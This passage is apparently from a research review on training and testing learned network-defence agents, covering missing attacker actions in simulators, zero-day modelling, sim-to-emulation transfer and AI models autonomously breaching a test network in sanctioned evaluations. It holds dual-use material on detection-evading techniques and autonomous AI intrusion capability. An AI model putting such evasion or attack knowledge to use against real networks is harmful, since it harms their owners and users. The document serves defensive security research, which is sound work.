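In limit hold'em, however, their larger and more detailed models consistently produced less exploitable strategies, so the reversals in Leduc may be uncommon in larger games. But the models they compared simplified the cards by grouping similar hands, and limit poker never offers more than three actions. The experiments therefore support the general warning about smaller games, but they don't test the effect of missing actions.

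Lisý and Bowling provide the most direct evidence on missing actions. Their program with complete card information, mentioned earlier, was prepared only for pot-sized and all-in bets. When the attacker could use 56 bet sizes, the program's measured loss rose from 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand to 2,403, almost 27 times as much. An attacker limited to the minimum bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in still won 1,849.

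Missing bets mattered much less for programs that also simplified the cards. One program from the University of Alberta lost 4,743 to an opponent limited to the bets in its model and 5,062 to an opponent that could use the full set of 56. A newer version lost no more when the opponent could use the full set. The crude card models already made these programs so easy to exploit that new bets added little. Missing actions may therefore matter most for the defenders that look best in the simulator, because those have fewer other weaknesses.

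The most important missing actions are hard to identify, which makes it hard to fix the simulated game by adding them. Brown and Sandholm (2015), in *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, point out that it is difficult to know which actions a smaller game needs without first solving the full one. The problem is worse in network defense, because nobody can list everything an intruder might do, whereas poker researchers can list every legal bet.

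### Letting one action stand for many

One reply is that a simulator doesn't need a separate action for every real technique. A generic *Exploit* action can stand for thousands of vulnerabilities, including undiscovered ones. If a new exploit gives the attacker control of a host in the usual way, the simulator may already cover it.

This works if, for every real attacker policy *a*, the simulator contains some policy *a′* that does at least as much damage to the defender:

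`L(d, a) ≤ L(d, a′)`

The worst loss in the simulator is then also an upper bound on the real loss. A designer can try to meet this condition by making the generic action faster, more reliable and harder to detect than any known exploit. However, a defender trained against such an attacker may reinstall machines far more often than it should.

Generic actions often represent an average instead. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, the attacker either does nothing or attacks. When it attacks, it uses one random technique from a list of 22, ranging from port scans to SQL injection, on every server it can reach. Suppose a generic action represents two equally likely techniques that make the defender lose 2 and 10 points. The average simulated loss is 6, but an intruder who can choose will cause a loss of 10.

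A generic exploit also can't represent an action with a different kind of effect. If *Exploit* only gives the attacker control of a host, it doesn't cover an intruder who falsifies the alerts the defender relies on.

Poker programs can go wrong when they treat an unfamiliar action as a familiar one. Waugh and colleagues give the example of an opponent who bets five chips into a pot of four. The program may treat this as a pot-sized bet of four chips, and from then on its count of the pot is wrong. Lisý and Bowling tried a softer method of matching unfamiliar bets to familiar ones. It reduced the loss from 2,403 to 1,981, with a margin of error of 224, so most of the weakness remained.

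### Modelling unknown exploits as hidden options

*CyGym* deals with the problem more directly by including zero-day exploits, which use vulnerabilities that the defender doesn't yet know about. At the start of the game, the simulator gives the attacker a secret exploit *z*, drawn from a probability distribution that both sides know. The attacker's policy can depend on *z*, but the defender's can't.

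Each exploit has five properties: which device configurations it works on, how long it takes, how much it harms the defender, how likely it is to succeed, and how it changes the device. The defender tries to do well on average over the possible exploits. Once the attacker uses the secret exploit, the defender knows about it for the rest of the game.

This is better than leaving zero-days out, because the defender can prepare for an exploit without knowing exactly what it is. In the Volt Typhoon case study with one secret exploit, the equilibrium defender's average payoff against the equilibrium attacker was about −32. Doing nothing scored −108, and a fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets scored about −1,500. However, the secret exploits in this test came from the same distribution that the defender had prepared for.

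Optimising for the average may also leave the defender unprotected against a rare exploit. In the small game, suppose the attacker has X with probability *q*, and the defender knows this. For *p* between 5/12 and 11/16, an attacker without X inflicts at most 3 + 6*p*, and an attacker with X inflicts 14 − 10*p*. The defender's average loss is

`(1 − q)(3 + 6p) + q(14 − 10p) = 3 + 11q + (6 − 16q)p`

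If *q* is below 3/8, this average rises with *p*, so the best choice is still *p* = 5/12, as if X didn't exist. For example, if 10% of attackers have X, the defender's average loss is 5.93, but an intruder who has X still takes 9.83 points. Minimising the worst loss over all possible exploits would instead give *p* = 11/16 and limit the loss to 7.125.

*CyGym* argues that knowing the distribution isn't a strong requirement, because the defender can assume all exploits are equally likely. But if most possible exploits are nearly harmless, that assumption gives the few dangerous ones very little weight. A defender that optimises for the average may then ignore them.

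Even a defender that minimises its worst loss is protected only against the exploits in the modelled set. In *CyGym*, an exploit changes the state of a device with a vulnerable configuration, so an employee who approves a fraudulent login is covered only if the designer modelled this as such an exploit. It is also optimistic to assume that the defender learns about a zero-day as soon as the attacker uses it, since the paper describes Volt Typhoon as a campaign of stealthy, prolonged infiltration.

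### Revising the model during an attack

A defender could also start with a wrong model and correct it as evidence comes in. In the doctoral thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), Hammar acknowledges that its first four papers assume a perfect model of the infrastructure and calls this assumption unrealistic. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, by Hammar and three colleagues, addresses that limitation.

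It cites NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Security researchers first took it for ransomware, so many organisations responded as they would to extortion. But its purpose was destruction, and the mistake delayed effective responses.

The paper's method, Conjectural Online Learning, gives the defender a set of candidate models with a probability for each. After each new observation, the defender updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule and draws a model from them. It then looks a few steps ahead and chooses the action that would work best if that model were true. The true model doesn't have to be in the set. The method judges a candidate by its discrepancy:

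`average of ln( true probability of the observation / candidate's probability )`

A candidate that predicts the observations perfectly has a discrepancy of zero. Hammar and colleagues prove that if the real game stops changing, the probabilities eventually concentrate on the candidates with the lowest discrepancy.

If both sides' behaviour also settles, the result is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept Esponda and Pouzo developed for players with wrong models. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) defines it as a state in which each player acts optimally according to its own model, and that model is the best statistical fit to what happens when everyone acts this way.

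Hammar and colleagues tested the method in five scenarios. Depending on the scenario, the defender was unsure how far ahead the attacker planned, how many ordinary clients were using the network, how likely attacks were to succeed, or which alerts an attack would produce. In one run the attack always succeeded, but the defender's candidate models all set the attack's chance of success at 80% or less. Its beliefs still settled on the candidates that fitted best. On an emulated network of servers, the defender also adapted when the pattern of alerts changed, although both patterns were among its candidates.

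These are good results for errors in probabilities and alerts. But the attacker had the same two actions, attack and continue, in all five scenarios, so the experiments don't test whether the method copes with a missing action.

A model can also fit the alerts perfectly and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose X produces the same alerts as A3, and the defender can't see the damage until later. The defender's models include only A1, A2 and A3, so it concludes that the attacker is using A3. Its best response is D2, which loses 3 points against A3, while D1 loses 9. But against X, D2 loses 14 points, the largest loss in the table.

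Neither side has a reason to change, because the attacker can't do better than 14 points and the alerts match the defender's model exactly. The pair is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the defender expects to lose 3 points but loses 14. The defender would have done better to keep its original equilibrium strategy from the simulator, which loses 9.83 to X.

If X produced unusual alerts instead, even the best candidate model would predict them badly, and the defender could treat the poor predictions as a warning. The proof of convergence doesn't cover an observation to which every candidate assigns zero probability, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. A designer can avoid that by giving every observation at least a small probability, but the warning still comes only after the attacker has used X.

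Recent response planners make similar assumptions. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) infers which attack is under way from a set of admissible attack sequences, so the planner still depends on that set. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, acknowledge that the attacker's tactics are generally unknown and that reinforcement learning needs an accurate simulator, which is rarely available. Their system uses a language model to write recovery commands, so its responses aren't limited to a fixed list. But a separate planner chooses which server to recover first by simulating how the attack might spread along a graph of possible attack steps, and it never simulates a step that is missing from the graph.

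## Testing defenders against added actions, emulated networks and capable AI attackers

The easiest way to measure how much a missing action matters is to add it to the simulator and train a new attacker that can use it. Moving the defender to an emulated network, in which virtual machines run real software, takes more engineering and much more time per episode. The most demanding test uses a human or AI attacker that can run any command on such a network.

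### Adding two actions to CAGE 2

In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos gave the CAGE 2 attacker two new abilities. One is denial of service, which floods a host's services until the attacker stops the flood. The attacker can't advance on a host while flooding it, because the flood uses up the bandwidth. The other is a stealthy exploit, which the defender's *Monitor* action detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit it replaces.

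Two defenders, CardiffUni (the competition winner) and a version of KEEP that plays CAGE 2, were trained without these abilities and were then frozen. The attackers B-line and Meander never succeeded with *Impact* against either defender.

A new attacker must complete a long sequence of steps before it can disrupt the operational server, so Potteiger and colleagues reward it in stages. They define the stages with a behavior tree, a chart of subtasks and the order in which to attempt them. If denial of service is available, the attacker first earns rewards for flooding at least three hosts. It then earns rewards for breaking into an enterprise server, then the operational server, and finally for repeating *Impact* for as long as possible. In the full version of the method, the attacker's policy also receives the current stage as an input.

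Potteiger and colleagues also made the search easier by having the attacker pick only a host, where a single action carries out the next step of the attack. Each training run took 1.25 million simulator steps, and all the experiments ran on one workstation. They trained four attackers for each combination and kept the most successful.

The table shows the share of time steps in which *Impact* succeeded, over 1,000 episodes. The plain reward is based on the defender's penalties, excluding the one for *Restore*.

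| Defender | Attacker's actions | Plain reward | Staged reward | Staged reward, with stage as input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardiffUni | Original | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| CardiffUni | With denial of service | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CardiffUni | With stealthy exploit | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| CardiffUni | With both | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| KEEP | Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KEEP | With denial of service | 0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
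| KEEP | With stealthy exploit | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| KEEP | With both | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

CardiffUni, which won the competition, was badly exploitable even in the original game. A new attacker could already disrupt the operational server in about two thirds of all time steps without the added actions, so we can learn little about those actions from CardiffUni's results.

KEEP is the more useful case because it shows the problem from the previous section in a real experiment. It held up well against the simulator's own actions but failed when the attacker got one more. With the original actions, none of the new attackers ever succeeded with *Impact*, and the full method's attacker took 42.1 points per episode, compared with 16.8 for Meander. A tester who stopped there could reasonably have called KEEP hard to exploit. With the stealthy exploit added, the same method produced an attacker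 that took 757.5 points from KEEP, 18 times as much.

The stealthy exploit is arguably not a new action, since it differs from the old one only in how often the defender detects it. But an error of 85 percentage points in the detection rate is far too large for the earlier bound on wrong probabilities to be useful. Denial of service has a new kind of effect, and it also defeated KEEP, which lost 392.4 points.

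Adding an action doesn't test a defender well if the attacker doesn't learn to use it. When given denial of service, the attacker with the plain reward never succeeded with *Impact* against KEEP, so a tester with only that attacker might have concluded that the new action was harmless.

The staged reward has limits too. Extra options can't hurt an attacker that uses them perfectly, but against KEEP, the attacker with both new abilities succeeded less often than the one with only the stealthy exploit, at 0.63 instead of 0.71. The likely reason is that the staged reward pushes the attacker to flood three hosts first, whether or not that helps. (KEEP still lost more points to this attacker, 894.1, so a tester who only counted *Impact* would have ranked the two attacks the wrong way round.)

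### Retraining the defender

Potteiger and colleagues then continued training KEEP against a mix of the new attacker, B-line and Meander, separately for each set of actions. They left out CardiffUni because its rule for choosing between specialists didn't fit their training method.

| Attacker's actions | Original KEEP against new attacker | Retrained KEEP against the same attacker | Retrained KEEP against B-line | Retrained KEEP against Meander |
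|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −42.1 | −35.9 | −17.8 | −21.1 |
| With denial of service | −392.4 | −21.3 | −19.1 | −21.5 |
| With stealthy exploit | −757.5 | −55.2 | −24.9 | −21.7 |
| With both | −894.1 | −39.7 | −21.2 | −18.8 |

In the three games with added actions, retraining removed 93% to 96% of the loss. The attacker's success rate fell to 0.08 in the game with the stealthy exploit and to zero in the other two. Against the old scripts, the original KEEP scored −14.9 (B-line) and −16.8 (Meander), and retraining lowered its scores by a modest 2 to 10 points.

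The retrained defender's results are impressive, but it had trained against every opponent in the table. The original KEEP also looked excellent against its training opponents. Potteiger and colleagues don't report the obvious next test, which is to freeze the retrained defender and train another attacker against it. That test matters because Go programs that had learned to stop one attack often lost to the next.

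The retrained defender has also faced only the two abilities that the researchers added. A tester could get some idea of how it would cope with a third by leaving one of the two out of retraining, for example by retraining KEEP against denial of service alone and testing it against the stealthy exploit. This would show whether preparing for one new action helps against another, though not how the defender would handle unknown actions in general.

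Potteiger and colleagues acknowledge that designing the behavior tree by hand takes expertise. Someone also has to think of the action and roughly how an intruder would use it, so the method is best suited to known techniques that a simulator's designers left out.

### From a simulator to an emulated network

An emulated network replaces many of a simulator's assumptions, because its alerts, delays and failures come from real software. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) summarises advice from a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It divides the difference between a simulator and a real network into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap covers how the machines, users and attackers behave. The modelling gap covers how the learning problem represents them, including what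 the defender observes, which actions it has, how time passes and what earns a reward.

The workshop's participants repeatedly complained about "magic" observations, which give the defender information that no monitoring tool could reliably provide, such as whether a host is compromised. A defender that relies on such an observation may do well against every simulated attacker but fail on a real network, even against a simple attack. Emulation is a good way to catch this problem, so Hicks and colleagues advise developers to check a simulator's observations, actions and outcomes against emulated or real software from the start.

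Hammar and Stadler took much the same approach. They built an emulated network of 31 devices with working servers, databases and the Snort intrusion detection system. Clients arrived at random, about 20 per 30-second time step. They recorded 23,000 time steps to estimate how many alerts to expect with and without an intrusion, and the simulator drew its alerts from these estimates. They trained both sides in the simulator and then used the emulated network as a test.

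In each of four training runs, Hammar and Stadler ran 500 episodes in the simulator and five on the emulated network after every round of training. The estimated exploitability settled at small values in both environments. Intrusions lasted an average of two time steps against the learned defender and three against the rule based on Snort.

The rule that acts on any alert cut the length of intrusions to almost zero, but only because it tended to use all seven of its measures, including blocking the gateway, before an intrusion had begun. It would have ranked best on intrusion length alone, even though it was the most disruptive defender.

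This is good evidence that the simulator's alerts were realistic enough for the strategies to carry over. However, Hammar and Stadler had fitted the simulator to the same emulated network, which made the test easier to pass. The attacker also still controlled only the timing of the intrusion, so it couldn't choose the most damaging command or write a new one.

The UK's CAESAR, a paired simulator and emulator described in Miles's poster, builds its action lists around real security tools. The defender acts through Elastic's security agent, which runs on each machine, and the attacker through Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating intrusions. Miles says that training agents in the simulator and then transferring them is more than 1,000 times as fast as training on a real system.

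The poster reports a first successful transfer of agents into the emulator but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much performance the agents lost. Although Cobalt Strike can do far more than any simulator models, the emulated attacker probably had no action that the simulator lacked, because the agents pick actions from a list and the developers kept the simulator and emulator tightly coupled.

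Hicks and colleagues mention another British attempt, which moved a defender from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, a test network of virtual machines and physical hardware. They cite a report that the move had some success after significant engineering effort.

Defenders trained on CAGE 2 are harder to move from simulation to emulation. Shaikh and colleagues describe CybORG as originally having both a simulator and an emulation mode that ran on virtual machines. But Hicks and colleagues report that CyberWheel's developers listed the lack of an emulator among six problems with the CAGE 2 version.

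### Moving attackers between environments

Several experiments have transferred attackers, rather than defenders, from one environment to another. They show how often a learned policy still works after the transfer. An attacker trained in one simulator could also be used as a held-out opponent to test defenders in another.

Results on transferring agents from simulation to emulation are mixed. In *NASimEmu* (2023), an attacker trained in a simulator moved through an emulated network of 10 virtual hosts and reached sensitive data in 17 steps, although unreliable connections made some of its actions fail. This was a single run that the researchers followed step by step, so it doesn't give a success rate. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) reports that in earlier work, apparently with CybORG, about a third of the transfers from simulation to emulation failed even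 though the network was small.

*Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes CyGIL, which generates its simulator automatically from an emulated network. Attackers have the same actions and observations in both, so neither has to be translated. This makes transfer easier, but it also means that attackers have no new actions in the emulated network.

Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tried to transfer attackers between separately built simulators. They trained the attackers in CyberWheel and then ran them, without further training, in NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim. The attacker picks a host to advance on, and a hand-written translator turns that choice into an action in the new simulator. Some versions add a learned encoder, a small neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike.

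| Method | Win rate in CyberWheel | Win rate in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and encoder | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The encoder cut the drop between simulators from 51.7 points to 15.3, but only because the attacker with the encoder was so much worse in CyberWheel to begin with. Saika and colleagues treat the smaller drop as a sign that the encoder learned something general, but the transferred attacker did no better with it.

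The encoder clearly helped in CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel. The attacker won all 20 games with it and none without it.

For emulation, Saika and colleagues compared only how often attackers used each type of action. On a scale where zero means identical, the transferred attackers differed from an attacker made for the emulator by 0.085 and 0.087, and an untransferred attacker differed from it by 0.111. This is weak evidence that the transfer worked, because two attackers can scan and exploit in the same proportions even if only one ever reaches its target. The researchers left full emulation to future work.

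None of these transfers gives the attacker an action that the target simulator lacks. The translator can only choose from the target's list of actions, so it either replaces an unusual technique from the original simulator with a listed action or drops it. Emulation and transfer are good tests for the errors in alerts, timing and probabilities that the previous section described, but they don't test for missing actions unless the attacker can also act outside the list.

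### Human attackers who avoid detection

Skilled human attackers can choose their own techniques, and *StealthCup* (2025) describes a hacking competition that rewarded them for evading intrusion detection systems. Of the 32 attack techniques the organisers analysed, 11 evaded every detection setup. The open-source detectors had false-positive rates above 90%. The commercial ones raised fewer false alarms but missed critical techniques.

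The competition tested detectors, not learned defenders, but a learned defender depends on the alerts that such detectors produce. The 11 techniques that evaded every detector had a detection rate of effectively zero, below the 10% that Potteiger and colleagues gave their stealthy exploit. A defender might still notice another step of the same intrusion, but a simulator in which every exploit has a good chance of raising an alert probably makes the defender's task too easy.

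The participants' methods also resembled those of real intruders. The organisers matched 28 of the techniques to an official advisory about Volt Typhoon, the campaign that *CyGym* used as a case study. A tester could use records from such competitions to decide which actions to add to a simulator first.

### AI attackers that find their own routes

AI models can now also break into networks without being given a list of moves. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help in every run they completed. Zero Energy has stronger security than earlier test networks and, unlike them, has no weakness deliberately planted for the models to find.

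Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

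An attacker that writes its own tools isn't limited to any list of actions that a simulator's designer could write in advance. Trident also uses language models, but the programs they generate can take only the actions that the simulator offers.

The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had no learned defender, so the result shows what such an attacker can do when nobody responds.

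There is some reason to think an active defender would make a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation of the older of the two models, found that the model solved 100% of individual challenges in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% in evasion, compared with 51%. Evasion is the skill that matters most when a defender is looking for the attacker. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Zero Energy result, because the targets were different and the Zero Energy attackers had a head start.

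The results on Zero Energy also show that a weak attacker can make a network look safe. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt on this network, but its successor succeeded in every completed run. Testers should therefore name the exact model they used as the attacker, and the network's owner should repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

### A trial that is still missing

None of the studies described here tests a learned defender against an open-ended attacker of this kind. The learned defenders faced attackers with fixed lists of actions, and the Zero Energy attackers faced no active defender.

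Hicks and colleagues recommend that developers use attackers that behave randomly, switch strategies and adapt, with co-training where possible. They also suggest using language models to get varied attackers without modelling each one explicitly. But most of these suggestions only explore an existing list of actions more thoroughly. A language model adds new actions only if the environment lets it run its own commands, which in practice means an emulated network.

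Zero Energy would be a good place for a first trial because GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 runs there without a defender. If a learned defender cut the wins to 6 of 12, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. If the defender stopped all 12 attacks, the attacker's true success rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. At the median cost of $168 per run, 12 more runs would cost about $2,000 in model usage, though a defender might make each run longer.

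Connecting the defender would be much harder than paying for the attacker. The defender would need real alerts as input and working responses on every machine, and it would have to operate for far longer than it did in training. At Hammar and Stadler's 30 seconds per step, the median attack would last about 1,850 steps, while a CAGE 2 defender typically trains on episodes of 100 steps. Hicks and colleagues warn that short, fixed episodes bias defenders towards quick wins, whereas some real intruders wait for months before acting. On a real network, attackers, users and defenders also act at the same time instead of taking turns.

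The tester should let the AI attacker try repeatedly against the same frozen defender and keep notes between attempts. Otherwise, the trial only tests the defender against a very capable held-out attacker, and won't show what happens once an intruder has learned how the defender behaves.

The trial also needs a conventional playbook for comparison, and a measure of how well ordinary users can still work. Without that measure, a defender could score well by disconnecting the whole network at the first alert, which would probably stop GPT-6.2 Astra every time but would also cut off users.
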